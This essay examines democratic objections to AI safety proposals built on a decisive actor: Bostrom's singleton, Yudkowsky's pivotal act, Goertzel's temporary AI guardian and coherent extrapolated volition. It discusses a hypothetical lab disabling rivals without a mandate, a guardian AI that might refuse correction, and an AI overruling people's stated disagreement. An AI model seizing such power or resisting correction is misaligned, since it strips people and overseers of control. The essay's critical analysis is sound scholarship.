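# Democratic objections to AI safety plans that rely on a decisive actor or a benevolent AI ruler

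## The three proposals and the democratic ideas used to judge them

Some AI safety researchers think humanity may survive the arrival of superintelligence (an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) only if one actor gets far enough ahead to decide the outcome for everyone. Depending on the proposal, that actor is a company, a government, or the AI itself, which would then govern. Democratic theorists and other critics object that such plans amount to rule by people or machines that nobody chose.

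Suppose a laboratory has built a superintelligence. Its staff have good reason to think the system is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. They also believe that a rival will finish its own system within months, and that the rival's system will kill everyone. The laboratory could use its AI to disable the computers of the rival and every other advanced AI project in the world. No government has given it a mandate to do this, and asking for one would take time and alert the rival. A supporter would argue that eight billion people will die if the laboratory doesn't act. A critic would ask what entitles a few hundred employees to decide this for everyone, and how anyone outside the laboratory could check their beliefs about either system.

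The case is hypothetical, but it combines views that people in the field hold. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sorted expert opinion into camps in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first developer of superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could stop all other AI programmes by threat or force. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect developers to lose control of superintelligence, which would probably cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The laboratory's reasoning relies on part of each doctrine, because it holds only if the laboratory can control its own system and its rival could not control the one it builds. If the laboratory is right about its own system, it is a decisive actor, meaning a company, state, coalition or AI that can impose an outcome on everyone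 else.

### Singleton, pivotal act and guardian AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines this agency as able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

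Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine. Its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals. A singleton need not be an organisation. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, Bostrom would count those values and the people who hold them as a singleton too. But a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. The term describes a concentration of power, however it was acquired, and Bostrom writes that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

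A pivotal act is an event, not a form of government. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term. Its standard definition is in *Pivotal act*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, which defines such acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Since about 2021, researchers have used the term for events that secure a good outcome from AI or make one far more likely. In practice, most of them mean stopping all other dangerous AI projects.

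The definition is deliberately narrow. Without a strict threshold, a researcher could argue that a paper on driverless cars and truckers' jobs helps save the world, because unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI. Arbital illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for lethal. An act that raises the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is highly desirable but not pivotal.

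The acts that pass this test vary widely in how coercive they are. One example, which would not stop anyone else's project, is to copy the brains of fifty researchers into computers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they get nearly two centuries to work on alignment in a week of outside time. Another is a limited AI that prevents any hostile superintelligence from arising. In "the nice case", according to the page, it does so only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. The democratic objections apply mainly to coercive acts like this one. An act must also succeed to count as pivotal. An attempt to stop rival projects that starts a war and saves nobody does not qualify, so a laboratory can intend a pivotal act but cannot know beforehand that it is carrying one out. Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, has proposed a pivotal process instead, in which many people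 and institutions bring about the same change of course through many smaller acts.

A benevolent guardian AI holds final decision-making power and uses it for the good of those it governs. One version is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected further. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a more modest version, a system about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, which has access to worldwide surveillance and controls a large force of robots. It would keep dangerous technology in check while humanity works out what kind of future it wants. It would be programmed with a mandate to give up control within 200 years and a strong inhibition against any action that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance.

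Under the majority clause, the AI itself forecasts what people would oppose, and nobody gets a vote. After 200 years, the guardian would hand over to a more intelligent AI, and Goertzel leaves open what would follow. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a guardian that holds back superintelligence forever. Goertzel saw two conceivable ways for the guardian to come to power. The leading governments could set it up together, or one party could install it without asking anyone else's permission.

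Three questions bring out the differences: who decides, for how long, and whether anyone can undo the decision.

| Proposal | Who decides | For how long | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | The highest-level agency, which may be an elected world government, a dictator or an AI | Indefinitely, and possibly forever | Voters could change the policies of a democratic one, but any singleton can defeat challenges to its own supremacy |
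| Pivotal act | Whoever carries it out | The act happens once; a block on rival projects may be temporary or permanent | It depends on the act: a block can lapse, while deaths are final |
| Benevolent guardian AI | The AI, within goals that its builders set | Up to 200 years in Goertzel's first sketch, permanently in other versions | Only if humans keep both the right and the practical ability to overrule it |

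The categories overlap. A guardian AI that no one can challenge is a singleton. A pivotal act may also create one, since Amadori and colleagues observe that an actor that forcibly stopped all other AI programmes would make its own dominance permanent. But a pivotal act need not produce a ruler. The fifty fast researchers would rule nobody, and a laboratory that blocked its rivals for two years and then stood down would leave no ruler behind. Arbital lists a unified world government with strong monitoring of dangerous technology as only a borderline case of a pivotal act.

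A criticism can apply to one proposal but not another. The objection that citizens could never vote the ruler out applies to a permanent guardian AI but not to a democratic world republic. The objection that the laboratory asked nobody applies to a unilateral pivotal act, but much less clearly to a guardian that the world's governments jointly install. Other objections apply to more proposals than they seem to. When a single state goes bad, other states may overtake it, take in its emigrants or inspire its reformers, and Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would face none of these checks. This is as true of an elected world government that goes wrong as of a dictatorship.

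In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) tests the idea of a superintelligent governor against existing theories of government. Rost's condition for being able to undo a decision is stricter than having an off switch: identifiable human institutions must have the authority to override or dissolve the arrangement, and using that authority must not require abilities they lack. Goertzel's guardian would have trouble meeting this condition because it has a strong inhibition against changing its own goals, so it might refuse correction if its builders had specified those goals badly. Goertzel would also program it to stay open to the possibility that it had misread its goals, but concedes that this is not a perfect solution.

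### Legitimacy and political authority

Being able to do something does not make it morally permissible. Legitimacy is the moral permissibility of wielding political power, and it depends on how someone gained the power as well as on how they use it. Political authority is a right to make decisions that others are bound to obey. The philosopher David Estlund (2009) draws a similar distinction in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* between a moral permission to enforce a law and a moral reason to obey it. If the laboratory's act were legitimate, the laboratory would do no wrong in shutting down its rivals. If it also had political authority, the rivals would have a duty to comply and not to rebuild in secret. Someone could accept that the laboratory is permitted to act and still deny that anyone has a duty to obey it.

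An actor can rule effectively without having any right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes de facto authorities, which claim a right to rule and meet with enough acquiescence to rule effectively, whether or not they have that right. It also describes a sense of legitimacy, going back to the sociologist Max Weber, that concerns only what people believe about their rulers. A guardian AI that everyone trusted would be legitimate in Weber's sense even if it had manipulated them into trusting it. The democratic objections concern legitimacy in the moral sense, which depends on whether a ruler actually has the right to rule.

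Philosophers disagree about whether a ruler that gained power wrongly can become legitimate by ruling well. John Rawls held that just institutions are necessarily legitimate, though legitimate ones may be unjust. Philip Pettit holds that justice and legitimacy can each exist without the other, because legitimacy depends on whether a state imposes its social order in an appropriate way. On Pettit's view, a ruler that seized power could not become legitimate merely by imposing a just order.

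### Guardianship, epistocracy and technocracy

The political scientist Robert Dahl used the word guardianship for rule by a minority that claims special qualifications to govern. In *On Democracy* (Dahl, 1998), he called it the major rival to democratic ideas and took the name from Plato's Guardians. In *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), an earlier lecture on who should control nuclear weapons, he said guardians would need technical knowledge, moral knowledge of the public good, and the will to pursue it. He also found versions of the idea in Confucius and in Lenin's vanguard party.

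Would-be guardians may sincerely promise to weigh everyone's interests equally, and claim only to know better how to serve them. For this reason Dahl, who rejected guardianship, did not think a belief in human equality was enough to refute it. A democrat also has to answer the claim that guardians are more competent.

Epistocracy is rule by whoever is most likely to make correct decisions. It is the broader idea, because it doesn't have to give all power to a few people. John Stuart Mill proposed giving every adult a vote and the better educated several votes, a scheme philosophers class as epistocratic. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) extends the term to deference to a superintelligent agent. It warns that citizens' authorisation of their leaders, which is ordinarily conditional, would in effect become unconditional, because few would feel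 qualified to resist a judgment they believed to be superintelligent.

Technocracy is government in which technical experts decide questions that belong to public political choice. Experts can decide how to disable a data centre, for example, but how much risk of war to accept in doing so is a political question. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison in which rule by human experts and decision making by AI both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but AI can make those decisions harder for citizens to understand and challenge. Central banks and regulators are run by experts but need not be technocratic, because legislatures delegate power to them, monitor the results and can take the power back. Rost argues that a superintelligent delegate would put this arrangement at risk, because it would understand its overseers far better than they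 understood it.

### Two kinds of reason for democracy

Instrumental arguments for democracy appeal to its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* gives several. Mill thought that sharing political power forces decision-makers to consider the interests of more people. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. His explanation was that elections and public criticism give politicians an incentive to prevent famine.

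A more mathematical argument starts from a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet. If a vote has a correct answer, each voter is more likely than not to find it, everyone votes sincerely, and the votes are statistically independent, then the probability that the majority is right approaches one as the electorate grows. For 10,000 voters, each with a 51 percent chance of picking the better of two options, the binomial formula gives a probability of about 98 percent (the entry's own figure of 99.97 percent is too high). Real voters persuade one another and share biases, so critics doubt that the assumptions ever hold. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, also point out that an epistocrat could apply the theorem to an electorate made up only of experts.

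According to non-instrumental arguments, the democratic method is valuable in itself, usually as a way of treating people as equals. Peter Singer argues that when people insist on different arrangements for a life they share, each in effect claims to be its dictator, and an equal vote is a fair compromise among those claims. Niko Kolodny argues that having more power to use force over others brings higher social status, so people can relate as equals only if they share political power equally. Pettit's ideal of non-domination supports a similar conclusion. As Rost applies it, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate citizens who could not effectively contest what it did.

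Disputes over who should choose an AI's values divide in the same way. Some critics of leaving the choice to experts predict that the resulting systems will favour particular groups and worsen inequality. Others object to having values imposed at all, which Steingrüber and Baum class as a non-instrumental objection because it would apply even if the consequences were good.

Instrumental reasons for democracy depend on whether it produces better outcomes than the alternatives. If a guardian AI prevented famine more reliably than any parliament, Sen's observation would no longer favour the parliament. Some philosophers, including Richard Arneson, accept this implication and hold more generally that only the quality of the outcomes can justify giving one person power over another. Non-instrumental reasons would still apply if the AI succeeded, but anyone who relies on them has to say how much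 worse an outcome they would accept for the sake of political equality, and in the laboratory's case the worse outcome may be extinction.

Many theorists combine the two. Estlund argues that fairness is not enough, since a coin toss gives everyone equal influence over the result, namely none, and nobody would accept laws made that way. A procedure also needs some tendency to reach good decisions, and people with a wide range of reasonable outlooks must be able to accept that it has one. Estlund's model is the jury trial. A properly conducted trial can bind people even when the verdict is mistaken, so a vigilante who punishes an acquitted man does wrong even if the man was guilty. That judgment depends on a trial having taken place, and it leaves open what a person may do where no court exists.

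## The case for one decisive actor or intervention

The argument for a decisive actor doesn't assume that AI researchers are wiser than everyone else. It rests on a forecast that many groups will be able to build superintelligence and that a mistake by any of them could be the last. The best-known statement of it is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities at or above the human level, will kill everyone. Yudkowsky had defended much of it the year before in a long written conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. In outline:

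1. A misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone.
2. Soon after the first project is able to build one, many others will be able to as well.
3. One failure by any of them is enough, because nobody survives to try again.
4. Voluntary restraint will not hold across all of them.
5. So humanity survives only if someone is able to stop the rest.

### Why someone would have to stop the rest

Yudkowsky expects AI to quickly go well beyond human ability. In *AGI Ruin*, he cites the precedent of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed everything humans had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself. He argues that a system with a similar lead in science and engineering could build up its own physical power without human help, and that humans would lose any conflict with it. He also thinks that developers using current methods would almost certainly fail to align it,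 even if success only meant that someone survived. He believes ordinary science would solve the problem if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

Engineers usually learn by watching things fail, but AI developers can do this only while their systems are too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky expects many faults to appear only in more capable systems, when it is too late to learn from them. He calls the first use of a system able to kill everyone the "first critical try", and developers would get no retry if it failed.

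Yudkowsky estimates that five more actors will be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading one, and that weaker and weaker groups will be able to do it after that, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He told Ngo that in the best case only a few actors would have the technology for three months to two years. These figures are his judgments and aren't based on a model or data, but the argument depends only on this period being short. A laboratory with a three-month lead probably wouldn't have time to ask governments for a mandate, as one with a ten-year lead could.

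Ngo's main political challenge was to the premise about restraint. Yudkowsky accepts that the most powerful actors might all hold back for a while, but he thinks this would only postpone the deadline unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. Ngo suggested two less drastic ways out. Monitoring of AI projects might become good enough for the United States and China to work on a joint project without each fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or researchers might produce evidence of the danger so compelling that world leaders would choke off progress. Yudkowsky replied that countries would never agree to monitoring strict enough to work, and that any monitoring they did agree to would fail once the know-how had spread. He also argued that using an AI to produce sufficiently compelling arguments would amount to superhuman manipulation, which he considers about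 the worst task to try to align an AI for.

Ngo also thought that someone reasoning like this in the 1930s would have dismissed the actual history of nuclear weapons as "insanely optimistic". That person might have predicted that people would be building nuclear bombs in their back yards within 30 years of the first one, and that governments would not be competent enough to stop them. Yudkowsky agreed that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, but pointed out that nobody has an incentive to start a global nuclear war. Ngo expected AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it is so much more useful. The premise about restraint remains a political forecast, and the few historical comparisons in the exchange support different conclusions.

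If all four premises hold, a safe but weak AI doesn't help, because it leaves every other project running. Someone has to carry out a pivotal act while few actors have the technology. Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying all the advanced chips that AI runs on. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it as a slight overestimate of how much power the real act would require. Every act he knows of that would work is, he says, politically unacceptable. In his view, no weak system could carry one out, and if humans could do it unaided, they could do it today. The actor would therefore have to run an AI able to kill everyone and rely on its design to keep it from doing so.

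The conclusion leaves open who should have this power. An international agency with inspectors and the authority to shut down data centres would satisfy it as well as a laboratory would. Yudkowsky's case for a laboratory acting alone also requires the premise that no body with a mandate will be ready in time, which is a claim about governments rather than AI. The objection that restraint only postpones the deadline also applies to some pivotal acts. A two-year block on rival projects helps only if somebody uses the time to solve alignment or set up lasting controls. In *Pivotal act intentions* (2022), Critch rejects the whole line of reasoning, arguing that planning to shut down all other projects by force also harms the institutions that adopt the plan.

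### Bostrom's argument from coordination

Bostrom's case for central power is older and more general, and it would still apply if AI were easy to align. A singleton of any form can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what seems best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom lists several that may have no solution in a world of many independent powers. One is an arms race in weapons that could cause extinction. Another is a race to colonise space that would use up resources all of humanity might have shared. Competition could also push human evolution in directions that almost nobody would want.

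Bostrom's list also includes extreme inequality, which could arise if a state or small group gained a technological lead and took enormous resources for itself. That group might become a singleton, but Bostrom notes that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. This is an argument for setting up a world authority early rather than leaving the position to whoever wins a race. He also warns that creating a singleton by force while other powers can still fight back could be damaging and dangerous, although trying to prevent one could be as well in some situations.

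*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) extends the argument to technology in general. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, because they require fissile material, which is hard to produce. Bostrom thinks that if anyone could have made a bomb from common materials, a few people in every large population would have used one, and cities could not have survived.

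According to the hypothesis, if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point acquire capabilities that make its own devastation extremely likely, unless it has left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

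- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely, so that many actors pursue money or power and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

In a note, Bostrom gives a race to build superintelligence as a possible real example. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks, so the race could end in catastrophe even if nobody wants one. Policing individuals would not solve this problem, so Bostrom's remedy is global governance strong enough to make rival powers cooperate. But if Yudkowsky is right that weaker and weaker groups will be able to build such systems, the problem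 would start as rivalry between a few powerful developers and later require policing everyone with enough chips.

Bostrom thinks milder remedies would help only a little. The world could give up particular dangerous technologies, but not invention as a whole. Halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut the risk from an easily used weapon by only 5 or 10 percent, because for some weapons one such person is enough. That leaves preventive policing and global governance. To show how intensive the policing might have to be, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI scans the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP.

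He also argues that waiting for a clear threat may be a mistake. A dangerous technique could be first used within hours or days of its discovery, while a surveillance system takes years to build and an international agreement can take decades. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, yet they managed only limited disarmament.

Bostrom concedes that all this could produce a tyranny. Despots could use the surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to make sure dissenters could not hide. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never be reformed. Building the system but leaving it switched off would still be dangerous, because someone could later switch it on, a risk he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests designs that require permission from several independent parties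 before the system can operate, but leaves open how likely they are to work.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims only to have found one reason for stronger policing and global governance, which others must weigh against the dangers. He says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency, and the means need not be fully legitimate. The argument does not favor a superpower over an elected world body for this role, so anyone who prefers the superpower needs another reason, such as speed.

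### Ten projects or one

The number of AI projects can greatly affect the chance of avoiding catastrophe. As a made-up example, suppose ten projects each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe that nobody survives. The chance of surviving twenty years, or 200 project-years, is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. With only one such project, it is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. In general, if *n* projects each carry a yearly risk *p*, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*nt*).

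Making all ten projects ten times safer does as much good as getting rid of nine of them. If all ten stay and each cuts its yearly risk to 0.1 percent, the chance of survival is 0.999^200, which is also about 82 percent. The arithmetic therefore supports reducing the total risk, but it does not by itself favour a single actor.

The assumption that projects fail independently is also strong. Projects that copy one another's methods may share a hidden flaw and so tend to fail together or not at all. If ten projects could only fail together, they would be no more dangerous than one.

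The comparison also leaves out *q*, the chance that the decisive actor errs or abuses its power. The actor could lose control of an AI during the pivotal act, start a catastrophic war in the attempt, or succeed and then rule as a permanent tyrant. It avoids all of these with probability 1 − *q*. If one project with a 1 percent yearly risk then remains, the overall chance of a good outcome after 20 years is (1 − *q*) × 0.82. The table gives the value of *q* at which this is no better than leaving all ten projects in place.

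| Yearly risk at each of ten projects | Chance that humanity survives 20 years with all ten | Value of *q* at which a single actor does no better |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 84% |
| 0.5% | 37% | 55% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 82% | About 0% |

Even a very unreliable decisive actor looks like an improvement on ten reckless projects, but it would have to be almost perfectly reliable to improve on ten careful ones. A supporter could reply that the actor might also stop its own project, which would end the yearly risk. The chance of a good outcome would then be 1 − *q*, and the actor would do better than even the ten careful projects if *q* were below 18 percent.

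Yudkowsky would reject these figures as far too optimistic. If each project carried a yearly risk of 20 percent, ten projects would have practically no chance of lasting 20 years, and a single project would have only about a 1 percent chance. At that level of risk, cutting the field to one project would not be enough unless the last project also stopped or was far safer than the others had been.

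His own premises also suggest that *q* is large. The actor has to run a system capable of killing everyone and get it right on the first critical try, using alignment methods that he says nobody has. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that he would accept an AI for a pivotal task if its chance of killing more than a billion people were below 50 percent. That trade makes sense to someone who thinks extinction is otherwise almost certain, but it would be monstrous to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent. A laboratory that acts alone makes this choice for everybody, based on its own estimate of the risk.

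The argument that many projects multiply the risk of a bad AI also applies to misguided pivotal acts. Bostrom observes that when many actors could each take some step on their own, the chance that at least one does approaches certainty as their number grows. If ten laboratories each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that they must carry out a pivotal act, there would be about a 65 percent chance that at least one would try.

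Yudkowsky himself has raised the danger of abuse, as an objection to the alternatives. In a reply to Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he asked what violence countries would face if they refused to let anyone monitor their computers, who would control the machines that enforced the rules, and whether the resulting "world dictatorship" would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he chose his own example to be frank about how frightening such plans are, since vague proposals sound less scary. A laboratory that planned a pivotal act would have to answer the same questions.

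### Soares on returning the decision

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addressed the problem of abuse in a 2022 essay. When he says that some people will probably have to carry out a pivotal act, he often hears the objection that a small part of humanity shouldn't have so much control over the future. He replies that it would be great if a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration were steering the arrival of AGI. Since none is, he argues, preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever happens to be there. He also doesn't expect a committee to design the future well, judging by how committee-run institutions perform today.

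But Soares agrees with his critics that a small group must not directly decide how the future goes. In his view, the group should stabilise the situation, so that nobody is about to destroy the world with AI, and then hand the larger questions to "some healthy process that allows for moral growth and civilizational maturation". It should not lock in its own moral opinions, those of any company, government or nation, or even those of humanity today. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals for the next 2,000 years. He also dismisses the idea of settling every aspect of the future at once by a binding worldwide vote.

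Soares thinks the most likely outcome by far is that developers fail at alignment and everyone dies. If they succeed, he is fairly confident that they will hand over decisions about the future well. Once the world is no longer in immediate danger of being destroyed, humanity can take as long as it needs to study its options. Alignment researchers have already made progress on how to hand over those decisions, and he doesn't find the problem especially tricky. He expects a team with the unusual competence and sanity needed to align a powerful AI to be willing to limit its own power. Most people would also do worse by their own standards if they froze their present morals. As far as he knows, all serious alignment researchers are trying not to impose their own values on the future. He writes that they take egalitarianism and moral humility for granted, and often say that if the job is done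 properly it shouldn't matter who does it.

This is a real answer to the charge that safety researchers want to impose their own values on everyone, but a much weaker answer to the charge that they would act without authority, because stabilising the situation is an exercise of power over everyone. The evidence about character is also weak, because it comes from people who do not yet have that power, and those who end up with it may be executives, investors or officials with other views. Soares gives no evidence that technically competent people are more willing to give up power.

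Soares also doesn't say who would take part in the healthy process, how it would reach decisions, or who would judge whether it was healthy. If the group that carried out the act chose the process, it would in effect be writing a constitution for the world, even if its members never voted under it. Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Soares leaves out fuller proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition because readers tend to mistake them for one more political faction's programme, and he asks more people to work on the question.

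Soares also doesn't set a date or a test for the end of the emergency, whereas Goertzel's guardian at least had a limit of 200 years. The group that declared the emergency would apparently also decide when it was over, and it could always find some remaining danger. If Yudkowsky is right that the ability to build dangerous AI keeps spreading, somebody must go on preventing its use long after the first intervention, so the group could hardly dismantle its means of enforcement. If it handed over the long-run choices but kept control of enforcement, it could still overrule whatever the new process decided.

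If the group handed over enforcement as well, the new process might want to compensate the owners of destroyed property, put the group on trial or allow AI development to resume. Soares doesn't say whether it could. Leaving the future open isn't a neutral choice either. As one reader who endorsed the essay pointed out, a future that stays free could include torture, and people who most want to abolish suffering may prefer to rule that out for good. Soares relies on the group to keep its word and offers outsiders no way to make it do so.

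## The case for rule by a benevolent AI

Soares's plan ends with a small group giving up its power, but he doesn't say who should receive it. Some writers would give it to an AI. Yudkowsky designed coherent extrapolated volition so that the builders of a superintelligence would not have to choose humanity's future themselves. Goertzel wants an AI guardian that keeps the peace for a limited time. The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein argues that sufficiently wise AIs should make most important decisions because they would decide better than people do.

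### How coherent extrapolated volition works

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A hasn't really helped. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. Yudkowsky wants a superintelligence to infer everyone's volition in this way, on much harder questions.

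The AI would start with every living person and give its programmers no extra weight. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, includes small children and uncontacted tribes because it would be unfair to leave out powerless people who will live in the resulting future. It excludes animals and the dead, at least initially, though the AI would protect animals if people would care about them after enough reflection. The boundary is also political, since the dead can't withdraw their support and people might accept "everyone alive" without a fight.

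The AI would then work out what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish they were, and had matured in the company of others. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting people, when his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he understood his motive, he would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition. Yudkowsky calls the difficulty of explaining a volition to the real person its "distance". Fred would readily agree with a volition at a short distance once he heard the explanation, but would find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

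Next, the AI would look for where people's wishes agree, weighing how strong they are as well as how many people hold them. A strong, settled preference held by 10 percent of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. Preventing something would take less agreement than steering everyone towards a particular future. Where wishes don't agree, the AI would not intervene. For example, it might stop a rival AI from killing everyone, but it would not decide which pizza toppings people eat. If it found no coherent wishes at all, it should shut down safely.

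Yudkowsky changed his mind about these weighting rules while writing the essay, and decided that if enough people agreed, they might need the power to rewrite the whole process without compromising with anyone. He regards the extrapolation as a starting point that could be replaced with a legislature, a constitution or a different AI if humanity's idealised wishes favoured that. The rule that protects a determined 10 percent might not survive the change.

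Yudkowsky proposes this mechanism because he doesn't trust his own values, or anyone else's, enough to make them permanent. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear getting it wrong. Neither they nor an atheist American programmer would want the other side's convictions built in, but each side could advise the other to extrapolate everyone's wishes. For the same reason, Yudkowsky refuses to include a bill of rights. He says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

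### Everyone counts, but nobody votes

The proposal is democratic in that it gives everyone equal weight. Yudkowsky dislikes giving extra weight to wise or kind people, which he says "smacks of disenfranchisement", so he avoids the plural voting that Mill favoured. But people contribute only through a forecast of what they would want. They don't cast votes, hear one another's objections or repeal a decision they dislike.

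When asked what happens if someone disagrees with the result, Yudkowsky replied that arguing with one's own extrapolated volition would be silly and harmful. He also guessed that an AI that displayed its reasoning would hurt people, who ought to work out their own philosophies. He added that the result would have no moral authority and that nobody would have to change their opinion to fit it. Citizens could therefore disagree, but the AI would treat their disagreement as evidence about their wishes and could still overrule it.

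Yudkowsky would not let a human do this. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the matter is settled, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. In his view, humans predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives in the name of helping them. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence. That exception is reasonable only if the AI predicts Fred's volition accurately and acts on his behalf, and Fred's protest would ordinarily be the main evidence that it doesn't.

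He expects direct voting to return once people are wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions, but the AI's process would determine when they had reached that point. He would allow an off switch before launch. A "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. After a no, the programmers could try another definition of what humanity wants, up to about three in total. He calculates this as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). Although that is very little information, choosing among three futures for the whole world is far more power than any voter has.

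The process could also produce something terrible. Yudkowsky accepts that 80 percent of humanity might turn out to be selfish even after idealisation and vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. Arbital later proposed a safeguard in which the AI would extrapolate the idealised wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, and use them to approve or reject the result for everyone. If the result was rejected, the AI would try again without the parts of people's wishes that would disregard others if given unchecked power. This might prevent the majority from keeping artificial people as slaves, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

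Even the method of combining wishes can be dangerous. One proposed method is a negotiation in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if no deal is reached. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that a cruel minority could exploit this. Suppose 1 percent of people would create a hell for everyone else, the other 99 percent would create a heaven, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Without a deal, an ordinary person can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting neither heaven nor hell. Ordinary people would therefore let the cruel 1 percent control everything in exchange for a promise to do no harm. Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 and added that anyone who might miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement the proposal.

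He no longer recommends it for a first superintelligence. If AGI is 20 years away or less, the Arbital page recommends a more limited AI that carries out a pivotal act. Everyone could agree, before they know whom the result will favour, that extrapolation should come next. That agreement would fill the gap in Soares's account if somebody could hold the laboratory to it.

### Goertzel's temporary guardian

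Goertzel thought that Yudkowsky's plans would need astounding breakthroughs, and that humanity needed protection sooner. Like Yudkowsky, he expected that nobody could halt technological progress or monitor all the groups able to do great damage. In arguing for a guardian, he also assumed that one only moderately smarter than humans would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that reliably does good, and that a permanent or very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable.

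The most doubtful premise is that a guardian would be easier to build. According to *Nanny AI*, a wiki entry on the proposal, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe guardian would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly superintelligence. If they are right, Goertzel loses his main reason for preferring a guardian. Goertzel replied to similar doubts that the hardest part is keeping an AI's goals stable while it radically improves itself, and that his guardian would be strongly inhibited from rapidly changing its own intelligence.

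Unlike a permanent ruler, Goertzel's guardian is supposed to leave humanity's long-term future open. But besides stopping catastrophes, it would help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of food, water and housing. It would also prevent the development of any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals, and that could include technology people might need to overrule it.

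The time limit could also be extended. Goertzel calls the figure of 200 years somewhat arbitrary, and says that if the hard problems were still unsolved, people could launch the guardian again for another couple of hundred years. If they solved the problems after 20 years, they would have to wait out the remaining 180. He also considers what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake, but his only answer is "Oops."

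Goertzel admits that the idea is odious, but he says the same of government, which he thinks people need because the alternative is rule by armed gangs. The comparison supports having some kind of protector, but gives much less support to one that nobody can dismiss for two centuries.

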